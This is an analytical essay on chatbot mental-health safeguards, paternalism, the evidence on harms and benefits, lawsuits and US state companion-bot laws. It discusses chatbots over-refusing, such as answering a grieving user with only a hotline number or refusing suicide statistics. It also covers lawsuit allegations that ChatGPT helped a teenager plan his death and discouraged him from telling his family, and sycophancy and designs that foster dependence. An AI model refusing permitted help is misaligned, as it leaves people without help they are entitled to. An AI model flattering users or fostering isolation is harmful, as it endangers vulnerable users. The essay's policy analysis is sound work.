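# Mental health safeguards in chatbots and the problem of paternalism

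## The chatbots, their safeguards and the charge of paternalism

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Those in wide use today run on large language models, systems that learn from large amounts of text how to produce a plausible reply to almost anything a person types. People use chatbots to write code and draft letters, but also to talk about loneliness, violent partners and the wish to die, often at hours when no therapist is available. Chatbot companies have responded with safeguards, meaning any measures intended to protect a user's mental health, from a hotline number to a ban. After several users' deaths, US states have begun to require some of these measures by law.

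Some critics think the safeguards are far too weak. Others call them paternalistic, objecting that they treat an adult who wants to talk about something painful as a case to refer to someone else, and that the referral can itself do harm. Judging this objection takes some knowledge of what the safeguards do and a little philosophy.

### Three kinds of chatbot

Replika is a companion chatbot designed to sustain a personal relationship with its user over many conversations. Wysa is a therapy chatbot designed to support people with mental health problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose assistants made for many tasks, and people also use them for emotional support.

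The labels describe what a company sells, but people also use the products in other ways. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that only 5% of people who turned to AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship. In a British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, 79% had used an AI companion, and their preferred "companion" was ChatGPT. The commission also describes a six-month study in which people who had started with practical tasks gradually began using the chatbot in more intimate ways, which the researchers called relational drift.

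JCOTS concludes that the distinction between companions and other chatbots is not meaningful for policy. That may go too far, since its report cites a study in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately to more than 80% of simulated adolescent emergencies, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. Although a chatbot's label is a poor guide to how people use it, the label may still be a fair predictor of how well the chatbot responds to a user in danger.

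### The chain of safeguards

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) is a primer for a workshop of AI companies, clinicians and people who have lived through suicidal crises. It sorts safeguards into three layers: the model, the product around it and the company's policies. This section describes the safeguards in the order in which they act, to make it easier to see how they fit together.

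Before releasing a chatbot, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected material, so that it responds to distress in certain ways. They also have testers try to make it fail. One problem they target is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Agreement is dangerous when a user believes that nothing will ever get better.

The next safeguard is a classifier, a model used only to score text for signs of risk. In Claude, a suicide and self-harm classifier triggers a banner with crisis resources. Meta publishes a classifier called Llama Guard, which has a category for suicide and self-harm. It lets developers who build on its models decide whether to block the reply, show a banner or do nothing.

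Companies differ in how their chatbots reply to a user who may be at risk. According to Saltz and Leibowicz's survey of public policies as of February 2026, Google's approach to a message with a high probability of suicide risk was to point to crisis resources and not continue the conversation. OpenAI's was to express empathy, direct the user to professional care and offer "grounding", exercises that steady a person's attention, such as naming five things they can see. Clinicians call the two ends of this range a hard stop and a warm handoff. A hard stop ends the conversation abruptly with a referral, a recommendation to contact an outside person or service. A warm handoff connects the person directly to someone who can help and passes on what they have already said. Participants in the workshop regarded the warm handoff from a chatbot as a largely unsolved design problem.

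An operator can also route the conversation to a more carefully trained model or to a human reviewer. Some companies already send expressions of imminent danger to review teams. One California bill would go much further. According to a State Assembly analysis, it would halt all replies after a second "credible crisis expression" within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the case.

Notification means telling a parent, a trusted contact, an emergency service or the police that a user appears to be at risk. In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to law enforcement, and OpenAI had cited user privacy as its reason for not doing so.

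The last safeguard is restricting who can use a chatbot. Anthropic limits Claude to adults, while xAI sets the minimum age for Grok at 13. The Jed Foundation, a US charity that works on youth suicide prevention, urges companies in its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* not to deploy AI companions for minors.

In June 2026, Partnership on AI, the nonprofit that held the workshop, published *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*. It sorts the responses companies currently try into six common types of "intervention", from crisis-line referrals to therapeutic techniques such as grounding. The chain shows where in the system a company can act, while this taxonomy shows what the user gets when it does. A company can combine several interventions in one reply, so asking only whether it has a safeguard is nearly always too coarse.

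Safeguards mostly become more intrusive along the range from adjustments in training to locked accounts, but the effects of training are harder for users to notice than a ban. If training makes a model overly cautious about death, everyone who raises the subject gets less detailed answers, and few of them can tell that a fuller answer was possible.

### Refusal and over-refusal

Suppose a woman tells a general-purpose chatbot that her mother died in March, that she keeps thinking about the last night in the hospital, and that she has to clear out the flat this weekend and does not know how to face it. The chatbot replies only that it is sorry she is going through this, and that if she is in crisis she can call or text 988, the US suicide and crisis line.

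That reply is a refusal, even though it contains no explicit "no", under the definition in *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who seek mental health support from chatbots: a model refuses when it fails, explicitly or implicitly, to engage with a request in a way that meets the expectations of the context. This includes steering the user to another topic. The woman asked for help with a weekend, and the chatbot gave her a phone number for a different problem. Because a full answer would have been both safe and useful, the reply is also an over-refusal, a term that covers redirecting or diluting an answer as well as withholding it. According to earlier research cited by Tang and colleagues, users can experience such replies as a "denial of service" and feel abandoned.

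The problem is that the chatbot gave her the number instead of talking with her about the flat. If it had talked with her and added the number at the end, she would have received a referral without a refusal. If she had written that she wanted to be with her mother, the case for a referral would be much stronger, and the case for asking her directly what she meant would be stronger still. A reply with only the number would still be a refusal, but it would be debatable whether it was an over-refusal. Saltz and Leibowicz think that cutting off a person in crisis may itself cause harm.

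Real cases can be more extreme than the invented one. The same primer cites a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND in which Gemini would not give the number of suicides in the United States each year, and ChatGPT would not name the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Those were older models, but the cases show how a safeguard can block the help it is meant to provide.

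### Three levels of disclosure

Whether a reply is excessive depends on what the person has disclosed. Clinicians commonly grade disclosures of suicidal thoughts with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. The PhenX Toolkit entry *Classification of Suicidal Ideation and Suicidal Behavior* lists the five grades in the scale's ideation section: a wish to be dead, nonspecific active suicidal thoughts, suicidal thoughts that include a method, suicidal intent, and suicidal intent with a plan.

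Three broader levels are enough for most discussion of chatbots, and *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) matches them to grades on the scale. Passive ideation is the wish to be dead (grade 1), as when someone writes that they would like to go to sleep and never wake up. Active ideation is the thought of killing oneself (grade 2). Intent means that the person intends to act, with or without a specific plan (grades 4 and 5). However, one entry in Saltz and Leibowicz's glossary uses "active" only for thoughts that already come with intent or a plan, so a rule that depends on the word should define it.

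Among adolescents who had already attempted suicide, those at the two highest grades had higher odds of another attempt during follow-up. But a person's grade is not fixed, and someone can move towards crisis and back within a single conversation.

The scale is also hard to carry over to chatbots because it is an interview. In Monterey County's copy of the clinical form, *Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) Full Lifetime & Recent*, the interviewer asks everyone about the wish to be dead and about suicidal thoughts and, if the person reports suicidal thoughts, goes on to ask about method, intent and plan. Unless a chatbot asks these questions, it has to apply the scale to whatever the user happened to type.

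In practice the grade makes almost no difference to whether a chatbot offers a first referral. Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026, a third of them at each grade. Every conversation produced a referral, 99.7% of them in the first reply. Users get the number whether they express passive ideation or intent, and this is objectionable only if they get nothing else, as the case of the grieving woman shows.

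### What makes a safeguard paternalistic

In the classic example, from *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time for anyone to warn him. Mill holds that a bystander may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. If there is only a risk of harm, however, Mill thinks only the man can judge whether the crossing is worth it, so others may warn him but not hold him back. He makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone in a state of "excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty".

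The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives the standard definition of paternalism in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Paternalism*. One party acts paternalistically towards another when it interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because it believes that doing so will make them better off or promote their good.

Under those conditions, fewer safeguards count as paternalistic than one might expect. A user who has chosen a friend for the chatbot's operator to contact in an emergency has consented to that contact. It is hard to see how a banner above a complete answer interferes with the user. The banner is closer to what the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call a nudge, which changes how people are likely to choose without removing any option. A withheld answer is harder to classify. Dworkin considers a father who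 doesn't trust a child with money and so leaves the inheritance to a sibling to manage. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is unclear whether the father has interfered with anything. A user likewise has no obvious claim to a company's reply.

Whether a safeguard is paternalistic also depends on its motive. Ateev Mehrotra of Brown University, who co-authored a study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide, told FOX 29, in *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions*, that one could imagine cautious lawyers setting the rule "Anything with the word suicide, don't answer the question." He thought that would be the wrong outcome. A company that followed such a rule to avoid lawsuits would not be paternalistic in Dworkin's sense, because it would be protecting itself, though users would get the same refusal either way.

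The charge of paternalism fits much better when a legislature requires the same refusal for users' own good. Dworkin would call such a law impure paternalism, because it interferes with people besides those it protects. To protect the few users in danger, it binds the operator and changes the conversation for every user who mentions death.

*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) sets out two liberal objections to paternalism that apply even when it saves some people. The practical objection is that, over time, a society that allows paternalism ends up worse off than one that rules it out entirely. The other is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy even when it works. Evidence can settle the practical objection to a chatbot safeguard, but not the objection about autonomy. A user who resents being handled may have a grievance even if the safeguard helped.

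### Why a suicidal crisis is the hard case

If the man on the bridge knows that it is unsafe and wants to die, the soft paternalist, who interferes only when a choice is uninformed or involuntary, may stop him for long enough to find out whether he understands what he is doing, and must then let him go. The hard paternalist may keep hold of him. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes Joel Feinberg, the philosopher of law who gave soft paternalism its name, as saying that the state may prevent self-harming conduct only when it is substantially nonvoluntary, or when a temporary intervention is needed to establish whether it is.

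Suicide strains this scheme because it is so hard to establish whether the choice is voluntary. *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (2025), a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, lists the usual grounds for doubt: the person may be acting on impulse, may be overwhelmed by present suffering, or may have a mood disorder that distorts their judgment. Any of these could make the choice less than voluntary, and none is visible from outside. The sincerity of the wish doesn't settle the question, since a depressed person can be sincere, and waiting for certainty is no use because death can't be reversed. Dworkin notes an argument that avoids some of these difficulties by appealing to what people would agree to beforehand. On this argument, because we know that we are all subject to depression, we would accept short-term interventions to find out whether we had it and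 to try to treat it.

*Suicide risk assessments* (2023), a critique of clinical practice, disputes that practice stays within those bounds. It argues that strong paternalistic interventions are more common than clinicians acknowledge, that the evidence behind them is weak, and that health services should abandon standardised risk assessments. This is a minority position, but it correctly identifies the weak point of soft paternalism, which permits a temporary intervention to find out whether a person's choice is voluntary. That intervention can become permanent without anyone noticing.

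The temporary intervention that Feinberg allows can be very small for a chatbot, which, unlike Mill's bystander, always has time to speak. It can ask a user directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves, and few anti-paternalists would object to that. Feinberg's argument does not, however, support a standing ban on discussing suicide with any adult.

A chatbot's refusal also differs from the bystander's intervention because it prevents a conversation rather than the crossing itself. A person may be in no condition to decide whether to die but still able to decide whom to talk to about it, so the doubt that justifies stopping a suicide does not automatically justify stopping the talk. Stopping the talk is justified on that ground only if talking makes the death more likely, as it plainly can when the user is asking about methods or the chatbot is agreeing that life is hopeless.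 In other cases, whether talking raises the risk is a question of fact. Children are a separate matter, since Mill's exception covers them and the burden of proof falls on whoever would leave them unprotected.

### The test of proportionality

Courts in many countries use a proportionality test to judge restrictions on rights. A measure must serve a legitimate aim, help to achieve it, restrict people no more than necessary, and do more good than harm. The test suits chatbot safeguards because people can apply it without first settling the dispute between soft and hard paternalists. They could use it, for example, to assess a hypothetical law that requires every chatbot to end the conversation and show a crisis line as soon as a user mentions suicide.

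1. The aim is legitimate, since the law exists to prevent deaths.
2. The law helps to achieve that aim only if people whose conversation ends this way are more likely to get help, or less likely to harm themselves, than they would otherwise have been.
3. It restricts more than it needs to if a chatbot that gave the same number and went on talking would protect users equally well.
4. It does more good than harm only if the lives it protects outweigh what it costs everyone else it cuts off, including the bereaved, the merely curious, and those in real danger who take the hard stop as a reason not to tell anyone again.

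## Weighing the harm against the benefit

The last step of the proportionality test weighs the benefit to the people a safeguard protects against the harm to the people whose conversations it spoils. For this, a lawmaker needs to know roughly how many people talk to chatbots about their mental health and whether it leaves them better or worse off. There are decent figures on how many people do it, but the evidence on how they fare is much weaker, mostly because studies seldom include the comparison needed to settle the question.

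### How many people confide in chatbots

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the most direct figure on suicide, estimating that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts weekly users at more than 900 million, so if the share has not changed, about 1.35 million people have such conversations each week. The estimate is uncertain, and OpenAI warns that conversations this rare are hard to detect, that small differences in method can shift the result, and that catching a useful fraction of the real cases means accepting some false alarms.

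Many more people talk about mental health without being suicidal, but the number depends largely on the definition used. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied two definitions to the same 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. It found 1,317 (0.21%) in which an identifiable real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem, and 30,394 (4.9%) that touched on mental health at all. A novelist asking how a depressed character might talk would presumably be counted only under the broader definition.

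Both percentages could be too high or too low. The conversations came from volunteers who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their transcripts, and people probably confide less when they know researchers will read their chats. On the other hand, human readers who checked a sample disagreed with a third of the classifier's "mental health" labels.

Surveys produce larger numbers because they count anyone who has ever asked a chatbot for this kind of help. In November 2025, a team led by RAND surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier (McBain, Cantor et al., 2026, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*). Of those who had, 42.8% did so at least monthly and 63.3% had told nobody about it.

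*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* collects surveys of adults in which 24% to 47% of respondents had used chatbots for such support. WBUR reported a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 16% of US adults, or about 40 million people, had turned to AI for their mental health in the past year.

### What the lawsuits allege

Most of the public argument about harm concerns particular deaths. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with characters on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company for wrongful death that October. She alleged that the chatbot had pulled him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship, according to KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. Character.AI argued,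 among other things, that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims go ahead. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and that over several months it became his confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused his death. The company said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that he broke its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT directed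 him to seek help more than 100 times. If the last claim is accurate, it supports OpenAI's defence but also raises doubts about how well referrals work, since that many did not prevent his death.

Many more families and users have sued OpenAI since. In February 2026 the company announced that a court had coordinated mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding. It asked the public to reserve judgment because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. By December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of them a father alleges that ChatGPT's dark philosophical discussions led his 15-year-old son to suicide. This claim is much broader than an allegation that a chatbot helped plan a suicide, and if it succeeded, companies would have a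 reason to avoid serious talk about death with anyone.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and those of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge in the eight October suits as making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, about products that were in fact harmful. The alleged harms include assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it, encouraging delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. A state could presumably win on the deception charge without showing that ChatGPT harms more people than it helps, much as a drug company can be liable for hiding a side effect of a useful drug.

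### What the safety tests measure

For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), Common Sense Media, a US group that advocates for children's safety online, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August 2026. Its testers rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. Some protections held, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but the alerts to parents mostly failed. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parent accounts received no alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the findings and defends its process for linking accounts.

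The group's earlier tests were more mixed. In November 2025 Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford laboratory found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had got better at handling explicit talk of suicide, but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people. *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) covers more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy chatbots. One of the most popular got the worst rating, but the researchers identified a safer design, which suggests that at least some of the danger comes from how companies build these products.

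Tests like these are good at showing that a safeguard doesn't work. If a parent's account receives no alert after an explicit disclosure, the failure is clear without a clinical trial. But the tests can't show how many teenagers come to harm, because testers choose prompts that are likely to expose failures, and bad replies to testers don't injure anyone. Estimating injuries per user from failures per prompt would require knowing how often real teenagers write such things and what they do after reading the reply.

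### Why a case cannot give a rate

The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 9 in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users died at that rate, and ChatGPT had no effect on any of them, about 80,000 would still die by suicide every year. Many of them would have talked to it beforehand. So 33 lawsuits (some over harms other than death) are compatible with ChatGPT raising the number of suicides, lowering it or making no difference.

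The cases that reach court are also an unrepresentative sample. A family has to find the transcripts, suspect that they mattered and get a lawyer to take the case. These requirements probably exclude many deaths in which a chatbot played a part, and people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have nothing to sue over. Causation depends on what the person would have done without the chatbot, and even a complete transcript doesn't show that directly.

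The cases are still useful, because a single transcript can prove that a system is capable of a certain reply and can show how the conversation got there. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges breakdowns in the company's safeguards and describes work to keep them reliable in long conversations, where several of the families say things went wrong. A developer can fix a fault like that without knowing how common it is.

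### The evidence of benefit

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can prevent suicide comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024). Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika about their loneliness, social support and use of the chatbot. Thirty of them, about 3%, credited Replika with stopping them from acting on suicidal thoughts. The researchers hadn't asked about this specifically, so other students may have had the same experience and not mentioned it.

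These thirty accounts need the same caution as the lawsuits. They are people's own explanations of why something did not happen, and there is no comparison group. The researchers surveyed people who had kept using Replika for at least a month, so they missed anyone who had quit after a bad experience or had died. The 3% therefore cannot be applied to chatbot users in general. But dismissing these users' accounts would be inconsistent with treating a grieving parent's account of what a chatbot did as serious evidence.

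*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Of these, 106 were given Therabot for four weeks and the other 104 were put on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, scores on a standard questionnaire fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it, which is a large effect for a month's treatment.

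Because participants were randomly assigned to get the chatbot or not, self-selection cannot explain the difference, but other things might. The participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, and people on a waiting list may do worse than they otherwise would because they are waiting for help. Staff also monitored the conversations, stepping in 15 times over participants' safety and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. The trial therefore tested a chatbot under human supervision, which is very different from what most people use at home. The trial was also far too small to measure an effect on suicide.

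Loneliness is easier to study because it can change within minutes. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that a session with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. People who feel less lonely straight after a conversation may be no less lonely a year later.

In the RAND-led survey, 91.7% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it somewhat or very helpful, although McBain and colleagues note that this may partly be because chatbots tend to flatter people. But a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey found that the American public thinks, on balance, that chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress. Both results are opinions, and neither group can observe how those users would have fared without the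 chatbots.

### Choosing a chatbot, and coming to prefer it

In most studies of AI support, researchers either assign participants a conversation partner or give everyone the partner they want. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated preference from assignment in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. In two experiments, 944 people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with a chatbot or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them one or the other, told them which it was, and had them chat by text for five minutes.

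Participants who asked for the chatbot and were given it rated their conversations as more empathetic, enjoyable and satisfying than participants who talked to a human rated theirs. Those who asked for a human but were given the chatbot rated their conversations as slightly more satisfying than the human ones, but generally no better otherwise. Another language model scored the chatbot's messages as about equally empathetic towards both groups, so the difference seems to have come from how participants interpreted the messages.

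This bears on the objection that safeguards disregard autonomy. About two-thirds of the participants wanted the chatbot, and they expected much less judgment from it than from a stranger. When they got a human instead, they reported a worse conversation. A safeguard that moves a user from the chatbot they chose to a human they did not ask for may have the same effect. The parallel is loose, since the humans in the experiments were untrained strangers, participants did not have to be in crisis, and an enjoyable conversation isn't necessarily a safe one. Still, the experiments give a practical reason, in addition to the moral one, to take people's choice of confidant seriously.

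The same paper also reports a 28-day trial run with OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants indicated separately whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI and with a human. In the personal group, the share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. The non-personal group's answers hardly changed. The free-choice group's answers moved in the same direction as the personal group's, but its fall in preference for humans was not statistically distinguishable from the non-personal group's change.

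People who talk to a chatbot about personal matters become more willing to do it again and somewhat less inclined to turn to a human. That complicates the appeal to autonomy, because earlier use may have partly created the preference that lawmakers are supposed to respect. But in the five-minute experiments, talking to a human also made people more inclined to choose a human. Afterwards, 45.5% of those who had talked to a human chose AI for the next time, compared with 70.1% of those who had talked to a chatbot. People seem to tend to return to whomever they last confided in. A friendship that began with a chance meeting is still voluntary, and a preference for chatbots would be suspect only if something more were involved, such as a company deliberately tuning its chatbot to draw users away from other people.

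The trial also does not show dependence. Shi and colleagues measured whom people said they would choose, not whom they actually turned to. At the end, most of the personal group still said they would choose a human. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it cannot show how a month without it would have changed them. Attrition was also heavy, with only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled included in the analysis.

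Two other papers come closer to measuring dependence. Fang and colleagues (2025), in an earlier analysis of the same 28-day trial, found that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may use it more. Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, avoided that problem by randomly varying how relationship-seeking the model was. Over four weeks, in a study of roughly 3,500 people, users came to enjoy the relationship-seeking models less, while their attachment and their intention to seek AI companionship grew. A month of use brought no discernible improvement in psychosocial health. Wanting something more while enjoying it less is a familiar sign of dependence, and this is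 probably the best evidence so far that some companion designs can foster it.

### The missing comparison

Suppose a 17-year-old tells a chatbot at two in the morning that she wants to die. Even a mediocre reply may have helped if she would otherwise have told nobody, but if she would have woken her sister instead, she may have lost something even if the reply was good. Judging the chatbot's effect on her requires knowing what she would have done without it, which is unlikely to be clear from the transcript.

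The limited evidence on whether chatbot users have other support is mixed. McBain and colleagues cite research in which four in ten US teenagers with a recent major depressive episode reported receiving no mental health services, so for many young people the alternative to a chatbot may well be no help at all. Yet in their own survey, 27.7% of the young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had consulted a chatbot, a higher share than among the others. This group used chatbots in addition to care, although they may also have been more unwell to begin with. Most users tell nobody about the chatbot, but this doesn't show that they lack other support, because someone can keep quiet about ChatGPT and still talk to a friend about being depressed.

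Each trial compared the chatbot with a different alternative. The Therabot trial used a waiting list, which is a fair comparison for people who cannot get treatment but overstates the chatbot's benefit for people who can. Shi and colleagues used a stranger, though they note that in real life the alternative is often a friend, a partner or a therapist. None of these studies compared the chatbot with a crisis line or a trusted person, which would be the most relevant comparison for a suicidal user.

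Effects on deaths are harder still to detect, because deaths are rare. At 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a trial would need nearly 4 million people in each arm to have a good chance of detecting a 20% reduction over one year. Universities can't run a trial that large, but a company with 900 million users could come close by releasing a changed safeguard to a random group of them first. It would still have to find out who had died. It would need far fewer people if it studied only users who had already expressed suicidal intent, because deaths are much more frequent among them.

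### What can be said about the net effect

Nobody knows whether chatbots have prevented more suicides than they have contributed to. Anyone who claims to know has to assume what users would have done without chatbots. The average effect may also be the wrong measure, because no court or parent would accept that a small improvement for millions of lonely people offsets a catastrophe for a few teenagers.

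It is reasonable to believe that a supervised therapy chatbot can relieve depression over a few weeks, and that many people feel better after confiding in a general-purpose assistant. It is also reasonable to believe that chatbots sometimes fail suicidal users badly, and that some companion designs make users attached without improving anyone's life. It is uncertain how far any of this applies to a new model, because companies replace their models faster than researchers can finish a trial.

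The uncertainty matters more for some rules than for others. A ban on emotional conversations with chatbots is justified only if those conversations do more harm than whatever would replace them, and nobody has shown that for adults. A rule that a chatbot must not help a user plan a suicide needs no such proof, because it removes a dangerous reply and leaves the rest of the conversation alone. The hard cases are the safeguards in between, which prevent some harm but also take away some help. To judge one of these, a lawmaker needs to know how it affects the people it applies to. That question is narrower than whether chatbots are good for us, and a company could test it.

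## Deciding which chatbots and which users a rule covers

A lawmaker who wants to require a safeguard must decide which chatbots and users it applies to. A broader rule reaches more people in danger but also imposes the safeguard on more people who gain nothing from it. State legislatures have made very different choices about coverage, even in laws that otherwise look similar.

### What the state laws have in common

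By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Three lawyers, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), compared these laws in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

All twelve oblige the operator, meaning the company that offers the chatbot, to tell users that they are talking to an AI. All twelve also require a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. Every state except New York and Rhode Island added protections for minors, and several forbid a chatbot to pose as a licensed mental health professional. (Whether a chatbot may offer therapy at all is a separate question, and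 some states have answered it with a ban.)

California and New York have each passed a second law since then. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) had a higher count in August, 16 enacted laws in 15 states, because it includes any law specifically about chatbots. By November, the Future of Privacy Forum, the nonprofit that publishes the tracker, had counted about 126 bills in 37 states.

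Few of the laws set a standard for the crisis protocol. Oregon's law requires "clinical best practices" in deciding what happens when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Hawaii's and California's laws both call for "evidence-based methods" of measuring suicidal ideation. Tobey and colleagues treat that phrase as a hint of clinical practice, but they name Hawaii's as the only law besides Oregon's that contains one.

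### Three statutes side by side

The New York State Legislature acted first, enacting Article 47 through *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025). The article took effect on 5 November 2025 (*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). The California Legislature followed with *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, and the Washington State Legislature with *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), or HB 2225.

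| | New York, Article 47 | California, SB 243 | Washington, HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | Anyone whom a violation injures | The attorney general and injured users, under the state's Consumer Protection Act |
| Money at stake | Up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Actual damages, which a court may increase up to threefold, plus legal fees |
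| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | At the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | Whenever a reasonable person would otherwise be misled | At the start and every three hours |
| Extra rules for minors | None | If the operator knows the user is a minor | If the operator knows, or the chatbot is directed to minors |

The choice of enforcer probably matters as much as the size of the penalty. In New York, one official decides whether to act, and any money collected goes to a suicide prevention fund. In California, any injured user can sue, and SB 243 does not say what counts as one violation. If a chatbot failed to give a referral in forty conversations, a plaintiff could argue for $40,000 without proving any loss. Washington sets no fixed sum per violation, as Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out, so users there have to prove their losses.

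None of the three laws penalises an operator whose chatbot refuses too much. Washington's legislature declared that it wants chatbots to uphold "user dignity", but it attached no duty to the phrase. SB 243 could encourage refusals. From July 2027, operators must report each year on how often they issued crisis referrals and on their protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". This requires reporting and doesn't ban the subject, but a nervous compliance officer could easily take it as a hint that chatbots shouldn't respond to suicidal thoughts at all.

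### Defining the chatbot

The narrowest definitions cover products built for relationships. Article 47 covers a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. A system has to do all three. Article 47 also exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Replika clearly fits this definition. ChatGPT may not, since it mostly answers what people ask and OpenAI can say that it built a tool for getting work done. Oregon's definition similarly requires evidence of relational dynamics such as memory, emotional engagement and ongoing personal dialogue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026).

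California and Washington instead look at what a chatbot can do. SB 243 applies to a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. It exempts a productivity tool only if people use it for nothing else, so the company's marketing alone does not determine whether the law applies. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that such definitions may cover tutors and assistants whose main purpose is not companionship. LAist's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health* assumed that SB 243 applied to ChatGPT. Washington's definition is much the same but omits the phrase about social needs. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, treats Washington's bill as a prime example of how broad these laws have become.

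Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska go further still and cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", even if it has no memory or personality. They exempt bots for business purposes and other narrow functions.

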